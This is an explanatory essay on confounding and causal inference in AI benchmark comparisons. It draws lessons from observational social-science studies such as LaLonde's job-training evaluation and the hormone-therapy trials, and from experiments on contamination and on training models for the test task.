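# Confounding in AI Evaluation: What Observational Social Science Teaches About Benchmark Claims

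## What is a confounder, and how does it enter a benchmark comparison?

AI researchers often credit a new training ingredient when models that use it score higher on a test. For example, if language models trained on a larger share of computer code score 5 points higher than models trained without it, researchers may conclude that the code raises scores. That conclusion can be wrong even when the difference is real, because developers who use more code may also do other things that raise scores. Epidemiologists and economists call this problem confounding. They face it whenever they study the effects of a drug, a school or a law and cannot run an experiment, and they have developed tools for dealing with it that machine-learning researchers have only started to borrow.

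The test in such a claim is usually a benchmark, a standardised set of problems with a fixed scoring rule. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list its parts as a learning problem, a dataset divided into training and evaluation portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Developers train the tested models in stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of text, mostly by predicting what comes next, and the result is called a base model. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. A new ingredient can enter at either stage. The supposed cause (here the ingredient) is called the treatment, and the supposed effect (here the benchmark score) is called the outcome.

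### What it means for an ingredient to raise a score

Statisticians define a causal effect through two outcomes of the same unit. A unit can be a patient, a plot of land or a training run. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, writes Y_t(u) for the response that unit u would give under the treatment and Y_c(u) for the response the same unit would give under the alternative, or control. Statisticians now call these the potential outcomes. The causal effect on that unit is the difference:

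effect on u = Y_t(u) − Y_c(u)

A causal effect is the difference between a unit's outcome under a treatment and its outcome under an alternative, but nobody can observe both. In Holland's example, a fourth-grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, so we cannot observe the test score the pupil would have had that year under the standard programme. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The definition also makes every effect relative to an alternative, which is easy to forget with training data. If the training budget is fixed, extra code must replace other data, and replacing web pages is a different treatment from replacing textbooks.

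In principle, a developer can measure a method's effect by training the same model twice. Wankmüller (2022) makes this point in *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP*, an early argument for treating performance claims in language processing as causal claims. If two versions of a system are identical except that one uses method A and the other method B, and nothing learned in one passes to the other, the difference in expected performance counts as the effect of the method on that system. But the largest models are so expensive that developers can train them only once, as König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. The result also holds only for that particular system, whereas researchers usually want to say that method A works better in general. Wankmüller objected that researchers in the field compare a few models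 and then draw conclusions about methods. In the worst case, this is like giving a treatment to one person, withholding it from a quite different person, and attributing any difference between them to the treatment.

The statistical way round the problem gives up on the individual unit and asks for the average effect across many:

average effect = average of Y_t − average of Y_c

The two averages can come from different units if the groups are comparable, and random assignment makes them comparable. If a coin toss decides whether each of a hundred planned training runs gets the new ingredient, the assignment does not depend on which runs have better engineers, larger budgets or cleaner data. Over many tosses, those advantages spread evenly across both groups, as do advantages that nobody has thought of or measured. The average score of the runs without the ingredient then estimates what the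 other runs would have scored, on average, without it. König and colleagues use the term exchangeability for the required condition that the treatment a unit receives is unrelated to its potential outcomes. A coin toss ensures this, but for models that other people have already built, it is an assumption that observational data alone cannot test.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used deliberate assignment to measure how much contamination, the presence of a benchmark's own questions or answers in the training data, changes a score. Exposure was the treatment and accuracy the outcome. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four candidate answers and no way to work out the right one from the task itself, and trained paired add-ons for two existing models. One add-on in each pair was trained on the answers to half of the tasks, and the other on the answers to the remaining half. Every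 task therefore had a score with exposure and a score without, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancelled out. Exposure raised accuracy by between 3.22 and 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language, from a baseline close to the 25% expected from guessing. Singh trained each add-on only once, so the uncertainty ranges don't include variation between training runs.

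### Confounders, mediators and colliders

When nobody has assigned the treatment, a researcher has to reason about how the variables came to be related. Causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, help with this. A third variable's position in the diagram determines how it affects the comparison.

A confounder is a common cause of treatment and outcome. In a causal diagram, it has an arrow to each, so the two move together even if no arrow joins them. König and colleagues give calendar time as a prominent case. Newer models reach a given benchmark score with far less computing power than older ones, and they also have newer architectures (the architecture is the layout of the network's computations). Over the same years, developers have also tuned their training data towards the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, a practice known as training on the test task.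 In the diagram, one arrow runs from the date to the architecture, and a second path runs from the date through the training data to the score. A comparison of old and new models therefore mixes any effect of the architecture with the effect of the training data.

A mediator is a variable through which a treatment affects an outcome. *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, mentions that a model that is bad at producing JSON, a structured text format common in benchmarks, can look incapable of a wide range of other tasks. The paper calls instruction-following a confounder, in the looser sense of something that interferes with a measurement. If the treatment is fine-tuning on instructions, "mediator" is the better term, though this is an interpretation of the paper's example. Fine-tuning improves a model's command of the format, which improves the score.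 Comparing only models with equal command of the format would therefore remove part of the effect of fine-tuning. That is a mistake if the question is whether fine-tuning raises the score, but may be right if the question is whether it improves reasoning in some other way.

A collider is a common effect of two variables, so in a causal diagram the arrows point into it. It does no harm if left alone, but it can bias a comparison when a researcher looks only at cases with a certain value of it. Suppose a lab trains 100 models, 50 of them with a new ingredient that has no effect on scores. In each half, 25 models score high and 25 score low. The lab publishes a model if it contains the ingredient, which is newsworthy, or if it scores high. Outsiders then see 50 models with the ingredient, half of them high scorers, and 25 models without it, all high scorers. The ingredient looks harmful because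 publication is a collider and outsiders see only the published models. They couldn't discover this from the published data.

Selection bias is the error that results when the way cases entered the sample is related to both treatment and outcome. König and colleagues describe a realistic example in which some labs test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. Because scores are partly luck, the best of several tends to overstate the model's ability, and the training choices of labs that have the resources to do this look better than they are. In some older writing, the term also covers confounding.

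### How large a false gap can be

For the simplest kind of confounding there is an exact formula. Suppose a researcher compares average scores with and without the ingredient and leaves out one other variable that matters. Then:

observed gap = true effect + (effect of the omitted variable × its imbalance)

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, offer the mnemonic that the bias from omitting a confounder is its "impact times its imbalance". The imbalance is how much more common the confounder is among treated cases than among untreated ones.

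The 5-point claim from the start can serve as an example, with numbers invented for the purpose. Let the ingredient truly add 1 point. Let some developers also train on test-style questions, which adds 10 points, and let 60% of the models with the ingredient have had this training against 20% of the models without it. A model with neither scores 50. The models with the ingredient then average 50 + 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 57, and the models without it average 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 52. The observed gap is 5 points:

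1 + 10 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 1 + 4 = 5

Four fifths of the apparent gain does not come from the ingredient. A researcher who knew which models had trained on test-style questions could estimate the ingredient's real effect by comparing only models with the same kind of training. Models that trained on such questions average 61 with the ingredient and 60 without it, while the other models average 51 and 50, so the gap is 1 point in both groups.

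If test-style training were equally common in both groups, the imbalance would be zero and the simple comparison would be right, however large the effect of that training. If the shares were reversed, so that 20% of models with the ingredient and 60% of models without it had test-style training, the gap would be 1 − 4 = −3 points, and a useful ingredient would look harmful. Increasing the sample to ten thousand models from the same population would narrow the margin of error but leave the original 5-point gap unchanged. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore describe robustness to confounding as "impervious to sample size considerations".

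A researcher can also use the formula in reverse to find how strong a confounder would have to be to explain a result away. Cinelli and Hazlett do this for a study of whether physical injury in attacks on villages changed civilians' attitudes towards peace in Darfur. After adjustment for village, sex and other traits, injured people scored 0.097 higher on a pro-peace index running from 0 to 1. A sceptic might object that people in the centre of a village were hit more often and also held different views. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, people living there would have to score about 0.4 higher to account for the whole result, which is arguably implausible in small and fairly uniform villages. In the invented benchmark example, a practice that adds 10 points explains all of a 5-point gap only if it is 50 percentage points more common among models with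 the ingredient. Someone who knows how developers work may be able to judge whether the difference could be that large.

In real cases, the omitted variable may be one that nobody has measured. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues of how fast the algorithms behind language models improve. Their equation relates a model's loss (its error in predicting text) to the model's size, the dataset's size and the calendar year, with the year standing for better algorithms. It leaves out differences in algorithm quality between labs in the same year. Whitfill objects that labs choose how much data and computing power to use based on how good their algorithms are. If labs with better algorithms need less data, large datasets will tend to go with worse algorithms, so the equation will understate how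 useful data is and attribute too much of the improvement to the calendar year. Whitfill calls this selection bias. Under the definitions above, algorithm quality is a confounder because it influences both dataset size and loss.

There is some evidence that the problem is large. In experiments that hold algorithms fixed, the exponent that governs the benefit of more data is around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so Whitfill's first-pass conclusion is that their estimate overstates progress by a factor of about nine. That figure is weak evidence, because Whitfill says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their data. The estimate could even understate progress, because the firms with the largest datasets may also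 have the best algorithms. Whitfill ran simulations in which true progress was 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and the omitted quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact sizes of these errors depend on how much labs are assumed to differ.

### Which claims need causal evidence

Confounding does not threaten every claim about a benchmark. The claim that one model beats another is about two finished systems, and a fair test can settle it. For scores to predict performance on new questions of the same kind, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the evaluation data be independent of the models (so no training on it), that the questions be a random sample from the population of interest, and that there be enough of them. A company choosing between two models for that kind of question needs only such a test, because it doesn't need to know why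 one model is better. Someone predicting the score of an untested model doesn't need to know the cause either. If models with the ingredient tend to score 5 points higher, the ingredient is a useful predictor whatever the reason, as long as developers keep combining it with the same other practices.

"This ingredient raises scores" is a causal claim because it predicts what would happen if a developer added the ingredient and changed nothing else. In the invented example, a developer who adds the ingredient expecting to gain 5 points will gain only 1. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that benchmark scores can show that certain architectures or algorithms lead to lower error on a given problem. That seems too generous unless the competing models are alike in everything else that affects error. Türkoğlu (2026) takes a stricter view in *The novelty exposed*, arguing that when several things change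 together, comparing complete systems provides little evidence about any one of them. Developers seldom report controlled comparisons. In a sample of 40 model reports, Türkoğlu found them for only 19 of 73 claims about new components.

The claim that a property of a model causes some behaviour, for example that a model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested, is also causal and usually harder to establish. Developers don't set that recognition directly, as they do the amount of code in the training data. Holland insists that a cause must be something each unit could have been exposed to or not, such as a pupil's schooling but not a fixed attribute of the pupil. Anyone who makes such a claim therefore has to say what intervention would change the property while leaving the rest of the model alone, and different interventions may give different answers.

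### Noise and mismeasurement

Two other faults can spoil a benchmark comparison, and they need different remedies. The first is random noise, which makes a model's score move a little when it is retrained with a different random starting point or on a different sample of the data. Wankmüller points out that the usual significance tests in language processing redraw only the test questions and so miss the variation from retraining. Repeated training runs address this noise, but Türkoğlu found that only 4 of the 40 reports document more than one. Repetition doesn't remove confounding, because the results of rerunning the invented comparison would still centre on 5 points.

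The other fault is a test that measures the wrong thing. Social scientists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test gives evidence about what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed more than four hundred benchmarks and found that about half of the papers did not clearly define what they intended to measure. Random assignment does not fix this fault. If a reasoning benchmark partly rewards tidy JSON, a perfectly randomised experiment will give an unbiased estimate of the ingredient's effect on a mixture of reasoning and formatting. Bean and colleagues suggest running a baseline that tests only the formatting, so that an evaluator can tell the two skills apart.

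## How often has observational research given the wrong answer?

Researchers can test how reliably they adjust for confounding by using observational data alone to answer a question that a randomised experiment has already answered. They have done this for job training, medicine and advertising. We can't estimate an error rate for observational research in general from the well-known cases, because failures attract more attention than agreements. But these cases show how large the errors can get, and in some of them later researchers worked out much of the cause.

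### A job-training programme with a known answer

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration in the United States offered counselling and a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months to people who had great difficulty finding work: women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and school dropouts. Administrators chose at random which qualified applicants got a place, so the difference in later earnings between those who got one and those who didn't estimates the programme's effect without confounding. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, estimated that effect at $886 a year for men and $851 for women, in 1982 dollars.

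LaLonde then set the experimental control group aside and drew comparison groups from existing surveys, as economists normally had to. One group of men came from a long-running household survey, and another from a population survey linked to Social Security records. In 1975, before the training, the men in these groups earned $19,056 and $13,650 on average, while the trainees earned $3,066. LaLonde tried to remove such differences with regression, which estimates the gap in earnings between trainees and comparison men who are alike on measured traits, called control variables. The table gives some of the resulting estimates of the programme's effect on men's earnings in 1978.

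| Method | Experimental control group | Household survey | Population survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple difference in earnings | $886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Adjusting for age, schooling and race | $798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth since 1975 | $847 | $425 | $1,714 |
| Difference in earnings growth, adjusting for age | $856 | −$749 | $195 |
| Adjusting for all recorded traits and 1975 earnings | $662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

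The choice of method makes little difference with the experimental control group, but with the survey groups, estimates for the same programme range from a loss of more than $15,000 a year to a gain of $1,700. LaLonde applied seven methods to six comparison groups of men, and 30 of the 42 estimates have the wrong sign. For women, the estimates ranged from −$3,363 to $3,578. Chance could explain some of the smaller discrepancies, since the men's experimental estimate has a standard error of $476, but it could not explain a discrepancy of $9,000.

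A competent economist would have rejected the worst of these estimates, so LaLonde also asked whether the usual checks would have led to the right ones. An obvious check is to compare the two groups' earnings before the programme, which should be equal after adjustment. In one comparison for women, the estimate was $870, only $19 from the experimental result, but an economist would have rejected it because the groups' earlier earnings differed by about $1,500. Another comparison group consisted of 118 women on welfare who were out of work. Their earlier earnings were within about $100 of the trainees', and all seven methods gave similar estimates, between $2,900 and $3,150. These were more than three times the experimental estimate.

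### What better methods recover from the same data

In 1999 the economists Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached almost the opposite conclusion from the data on men. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes their method. Dehejia and Wahba kept only the men whose earnings were recorded for both 1974 and 1975, which left 185 trainees, for whom the experiment gives an effect of $1,794. They then estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that someone with his recorded traits would be in the programme. They dropped the survey men whose scores were lower than every trainee's and compared the trainees with the remaining survey men who had similar scores. The resulting estimates were close to the experimental one.

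Much of the improvement came from overlap, the requirement that every treated case has untreated cases like it. In the household survey, 87% of the men were married, compared with 17% of LaLonde's trainees. A regression then has to predict what young, mostly unmarried dropouts would have earned from the earnings of settled household heads, and the prediction depends heavily on the form of the equation. Comparing very large AI models that contain some ingredient with much smaller models that lack it would involve the same kind of extrapolation.

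Imbens and Xu applied ten methods, several of them based on machine learning, to Dehejia and Wahba's sample. With the population survey as the comparison group, the raw difference was −$8,497, but every adjusted estimate was positive and several were near the experimental estimate of $1,794. The methods agreed even more closely after Imbens and Xu removed trainees who had no counterparts in the survey. Results were worse with the household survey, where the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. In the trimmed household-survey sample, the estimates were all negative, while the experimental estimate for the same trainees was $306, but the samples were small enough that chance could explain this discrepancy. On LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks data on 1974 earnings, most of the estimates were again negative.

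So the success that made these data famous may have been partly luck. Imbens and Xu tested for this by estimating the programme's "effect" on a placebo outcome, earnings in 1975, which the later training cannot have affected. The experimental data gave an effect near zero, as they should, but every method using survey data gave a large negative one. The survey men therefore still differed from the trainees in some way that the remaining control variables did not capture. We can't tell from the survey data whether adding 1975 earnings back to the analysis removes that difference. An economist without the experiment would have had little reason to believe the estimates near $1,794, even though they were right.

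### Hormone therapy and heart disease

By the early 1990s, many observational studies had found that women who took hormones after menopause had 40% to 50% less coronary heart disease than women who did not. The Women's Health Initiative tested this in 16,608 American women aged 50 to 79, randomly assigning 8,506 to a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin and the rest to a placebo. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reported that the trial stopped early, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. Women on hormones developed coronary heart disease at a rate 29% higher than women on the placebo (a hazard ratio of 1.29).

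The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 1.63, without adjustment for the repeated analyses by the trial's monitors. The trial therefore provided modest evidence of harm and much stronger evidence against a 40% reduction.

Much of the discrepancy came from selection bias rather than confounding, although confounding was an obvious possible explanation, since women who choose a preventive treatment may also be richer or look after their health in other ways. Many of the women classed as users in the observational studies had already been taking hormones for months or years when the analysts began to count heart attacks. In the trial, as Vandenbroucke (2009) explained in a comment in *The Lancet*, the extra heart disease occurred in the first years of treatment and then waned. A woman who had a heart attack soon after starting hormones was therefore likely to be missing from the observational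 studies' group of users. Hernán, an epidemiologist at Harvard, calls this "the most important bias you may have never heard of".

In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, a large observational study, as if it were a series of trials. At the start of each "trial", they divided the women who would have been eligible into those who began hormone therapy and those who did not, then followed both groups from that date. Each trial is small, so many must be pooled. A later Swedish study, *Contemporary menopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease*, combined 138 monthly trials, the first of which had only 331 women starting therapy and eight cases of cardiovascular disease.

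In the reanalysed nurses' data, the hazard ratio was 1.42 for the first two years (interval 0.92 to 2.20) and 0.96 for the whole period (0.78 to 1.18), so the large protective effect had disappeared. Hernán and colleagues attributed most of the remaining difference from the trial to length of follow-up and time since menopause. The Women's Health Initiative's own trials give some support to this. *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease by age* reports hazard ratios of 0.76 for women less than 10 years past menopause, 1.10 for those 10 to 19 years past it, and 1.28 for those 20 or more years past it. The interval for the first group runs from 0.50 to 1.16, so the result does not establish that hormones protect these women.

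Vandenbroucke concluded that "Neither design held superior truth", which seems a little generous to the observational studies. In a trial, follow-up begins when treatment does, but analysts of observational data had to choose a starting date, and for years many chose badly. AI researchers could make the same mistake by studying only training runs that finished. If a new ingredient made some runs fail early, the runs that finished would make it look better than it is.

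### Advertising on Facebook

Online advertising offers a way to test whether better data would solve the problem. LaLonde had about a dozen facts about each person, while an online advertising platform has detailed records on millions of users. The platform can also run experiments by withholding an advertisement from a random group of users. Comparing purchases between the groups gives the advertisement's lift, the percentage by which it raises purchases.

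*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2016) compared the results of 12 advertising experiments at Facebook with the estimates an analyst would get from observational methods such as matching, which pairs people who saw an ad with similar people who did not. The experiments covered 435 million user records and 1.4 billion ad showings. A later version with 15 experiments found that the observational methods overestimated how well the ads worked. In half of the experiments, every method was wrong by a factor of three.

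Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the comparison with more experiments and with double machine learning, which uses flexible prediction algorithms to adjust for many variables at once. For actions at the end of the path to a purchase, the median lift in the experiments was 6%, and the observational estimates were off by a median of 62 percentage points. For actions at the start of the path, the median lift was 28% and the median error was 115 points.

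The failure had more to do with which data were missing than with how much data there was. Facebook holds an auction for each opportunity to show an advertisement, which helps determine who sees it, but the platform did not log the details in a form that analysts could use. Gordon and colleagues conclude that observational methods may not work until platforms log these details. A few variables describing how the auction selected people might have helped more than any number of further facts about the people themselves. Outsiders who compare AI models are in a similar position, since often only the developer knows why it used an ingredient in one model and not in another.

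### One dataset, 29 analyses

An observational estimate also depends on who does the analysis. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on football players and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Each team commented on the others' methods without seeing their results and could then revise its own methods, according to the Association for Psychological Science in *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*.

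The final answers still varied widely. One team estimated that the odds of a red card were 11% lower for dark-skinned players, and another that they were nearly three times as high. The median estimate was 31% higher. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine found no significant effect. Between them the teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither their expertise, their prior beliefs, nor the quality ratings that other analysts gave their methods readily explained the differences in their estimates.

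Nobody can randomise skin colour, so there is no experimental result to show which team came closest. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, so the spread in results doesn't mean that the data could support any conclusion. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data and questioned the bleak conclusions many readers had drawn about social science as a whole. Part of the disagreement may come from teams asking different but reasonable questions, which can have different answers. A team that controls for a player's position is asking whether referees treat two defenders with different skin colours differently, while a team that doesn't is asking about all players, including any effect that skin colour has on the positions they play.

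If the red-card study had used a single team, its readers would have seen one estimate and one margin of error. That margin would have covered chance variation in the data but not the variation between analysts, which was large enough that some teams found a significant effect and others did not.

### The credibility revolution

Economists were already worried about this when LaLonde wrote. In 1983 Edward Leamer had argued that they should report the range of results that different models produce, instead of the single result of a preferred model. LaLonde instead proposed checking the methods against experiments, and the results had some influence on policy. By late 1985 there was at least a tentative decision to use random assignment at some sites of the federal training programme then in operation.

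Economists eventually responded by putting more effort into the design of a study than into the equations, and this changed the field. In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke called the change a credibility revolution. It mainly requires researchers to explain, before they estimate anything, why some people got the treatment and others did not, and why that reason is unrelated to the outcome except through the treatment. If they can't, more control variables may not help. Economists therefore look for situations in which a rule or an accident determined who got the treatment, and they study them with methods such as difference-in-differences, regression discontinuity and instrumental variables.

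Using one of these methods is not enough by itself. LaLonde's estimates of earnings growth used difference-in-differences, and for women they ranged from $1,833 to $3,578, compared with $851 in the experiment. The method assumes that without the programme the trainees' earnings would have grown as much as the comparison group's. But the women in the programme had earned $854 two years before training and only $393 in the year before it. Women often entered the programme after a bad year, so their earnings would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. An economist who had first asked why these women enrolled when they did could have anticipated the problem.

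The same question applies to the claim that computer code in the training data raises a model's scores. If some models have more code because better-funded developers could afford to collect it, funding is a confounder. Suppose instead that a developer planned the same mixture for two models and a storage fault removed a random part of the code from one of them. The difference in code then has nothing to do with funding or skill, and the comparison is far more informative. (Both cases are invented.)

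### When observational estimates held up

Imbens and Xu also describe an observational study that passed its checks. It used a survey of lottery players in Massachusetts in the 1980s to estimate how the size of a prize affects later earnings from work. Winners of large and small prizes differed because some people buy more tickets than others and some are more likely to answer a survey. But the researchers knew roughly how these differences had arisen, and they had data on earnings for the six years before each win. Those earnings probably reflect most of what affects both who ends up in the data and how much they later earn. Imbens and Xu's placebo tests on the earlier earnings strongly supported the assumption that prize size was as good as random after adjustment.

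In the job-training data, the original sample of men had only one year of earlier earnings, and most estimates had the wrong sign. Estimates from the smaller sample, which had two years of earlier earnings, came close to the experimental result when the comparison men came from the population survey. Dehejia and Wahba had also selected different men, so the extra year of data may not fully explain the improvement. In the advertising data, analysts had extensive information about users but not about what determined who saw the advertisements. The most useful control variables, then, were earlier values of the outcome or variables that described how people came to receive the treatment.

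Three further conditions mattered. First, the treated cases needed similar untreated cases for comparison. Without them, the answer depended on the choice of equation. Second, follow-up had to begin when treatment did, which improved the hormone estimates more than adding control variables might have. Third, the observational study had to estimate the same effect as the experiment. Part of the disagreement over hormones came from differences in the women's time since menopause and in the length of follow-up.

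Failing a placebo test suggests that one of these conditions doesn't hold, but passing is weaker evidence that they all do. For example, the 118 women on welfare in LaLonde's comparison group had almost the same earlier earnings as the trainees, yet the estimates based on them were still about $2,000 too high.

The two most encouraging reanalyses also had an advantage that ordinary observational research lacks. Dehejia and Wahba knew the experimental estimate when they chose their sample and methods, and Hernán and colleagues knew the result of the hormone trial. Both teams had good reasons for their choices. But the red-card study found that competent analysts can make many defensible choices, and the right ones are easier to recognise when the answer is already known. A stricter test would require analysts to commit to an estimate before they see the experiment's result.

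## How much of a benchmark gain comes from preparing models for the test?

If researchers suspect that some AI models score higher because their developers prepared them for the test, they can give every model the same preparation and see whether the gap in scores remains. This is possible because anyone with a copy of a finished model can train it further. LaLonde could not do anything similar, because he could not go back and give the men in the surveys the training they had missed.

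Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) did this with 56 base models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define training on the test task as any training that draws on knowledge of how people will evaluate the model, even if it uses none of the benchmark's own questions. For example, developers may add question-and-answer data to pretraining, rewrite existing text to look more like a quiz, or try several data mixtures and keep the one that scores best. Developers began to mention such practices in their technical reports in late 2023, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models from before November 2023 with later ones.

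### The gap between older and newer models

The comparison used two of the most influential benchmarks of the period. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K consists of maths word problems that take several steps to solve. Newer models might do better simply because developers spent more computing power on them, so the analysis controls for training compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. They then fitted this equation:

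accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r + noise

C is training compute, and r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options. The threshold c is the value of log C at which models start to do better than guessing. Beyond it, accuracy rises by α for each unit of log C. N is 1 for models from after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

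The estimate of θ was 0.073 (about 7 percentage points) on MMLU and 0.191 (about 19 points) on GSM8K. Both estimates were statistically significant, with standard errors clustered by model family because related models are not independent evidence.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data and tested them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and some that had scored at the level of guessing gained ten points or more. The newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks (−0.5 points on MMLU).

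The MMLU result is more precise than the GSM8K result. In a slightly different regression in the paper's appendix, the remaining advantage was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The GSM8K data are therefore compatible with a remaining advantage of about 6 points, a third of the original gap.

The pattern held with cutoffs of September 2023 and January 2024, and for 36 models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions or chat. It also appeared when the researchers split the models by language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese text beat those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and equal fine-tuning removed that gap too.

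Results were more mixed on five harder benchmarks, where newer models all led before the fine-tuning. Afterwards the gap vanished on GPQA and MuSR, and on BBH it shrank by 40% and was no longer significant. But it shrank by only 19% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 33% on the most difficult problems in the MATH benchmark, and both remaining gaps were significant. The fine-tuning data may have been a poor match for these tests, since MMLU Pro has ten answer options and most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the options to four, the remaining gap on MMLU Pro fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. That supports their explanation, but newer models may still be somewhat better at hard problems.

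### Recreating the gap

If task training explains the newer models' advantage, giving it to older models should produce the same advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took only models from before November 2023, fine-tuned copies on the task data, and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by slightly more than newer models had led older ones. A larger gap makes sense because every copy had the extra training, whereas some of the newer models may not have. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups further, the difference disappeared, which shows that this adjustment can remove an advantage whose cause is known.

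The second check changed the question format. Evaluators usually score two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, by cloze evaluation. They give the model the question without a list of options, then count as its answer whichever of the four possible answers it gives the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant advantage under this method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with the options listed, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. The gap on MMLU disappeared under cloze evaluation.

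A model that had memorised the questions should have had some advantage in either format. The result therefore suggests that newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests without necessarily knowing more. Contamination is still possible, because a model could memorise a question together with the letter of its answer, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

The same experiments bear on "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. On MMLU, the older models did no better than guessing until their training compute reached about 10²² operations. After the researchers fine-tuned them on 64,000 examples, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a seventeenth as much. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation between models before fine-tuning and 95% after.

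Other researchers had attributed such jumps to the choice of metric, arguing that accuracy hides gradual progress because it gives no credit for nearly right answers. But the jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which gives credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. Progress did look smoother with cloze evaluation. At least on these tests, then, part of the apparent jump in knowledge was an improvement in handling the format. Emergent abilities on other kinds of task may have a different explanation.

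### What the causal reading assumes

The appendix sets out what has to be true for these results to show that task training caused the newer models' advantage. In its causal diagram, a model's date affects its compute and the amount of task training, compute also affects task training, and all three affect the score. Task training is therefore a mediator between date and score. With T for the amount of task training and A for accuracy, and leaving out constants and noise, the equations are:

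T = f(C) + φN

A = g(C) + ψN + γT

Here φ is the extra task training in newer models, γ is the effect of task training on accuracy, and ψ is the effect of being newer through any other route. Nobody can observe T, the amount of task training, because developers rarely disclose their training data. But if fine-tuning brings every model to the same T, γT becomes constant, and any remaining difference between newer and older models estimates ψ. The amount by which fine-tuning shrinks the gap estimates γφ, the part of the newer models' advantage that comes from task training. The estimate is 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K.

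This assumes that fine-tuning a finished model has much the same effect as the preparation developers do during pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and accuracy. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. When they replaced the older models with fine-tuned copies of them, it was right 52% of the time on both, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The two kinds of preparation therefore have similar effects on scores, though they might differ in other ways.

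The fine-tuning must also be enough to remove any advantage from earlier preparation. The older models caught up, which is some evidence that it was. But when newer models stay ahead, as they did on MMLU Pro, it is hard to tell whether they are better or the fine-tuning was too weak.

The equations also assume that task training adds the same number of points to every model and that fine-tuning affects both groups equally. The second assumption was a concern because the standard settings made several newer models worse, so the researchers had to use gentler ones. They then deliberately favoured the newer models by choosing the best of five settings for each, without changing the older models' settings. This moved the newer models' advantage on MMLU only from −0.5 points to 0.5.

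### Is the preparation a real improvement?

A developer might object that task training makes a model better at the task, so there is nothing to correct. Some researchers openly pursue task training. The method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) scores pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the best-matching tenth. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard task training as cheating. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up.

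Whether to adjust for preparation depends on the question. Suppose model A scores 70 as released and 72 after fine-tuning on the task, while model B scores 60 and 75. Someone who wants to use one of them as released, on work that resembles the test, should choose A, whatever the source of its 10-point lead. A company that plans to fine-tune the model on its own data should probably choose B. A researcher who credits A's lead to its architecture would be wrong, because B leads when both models have the same preparation.

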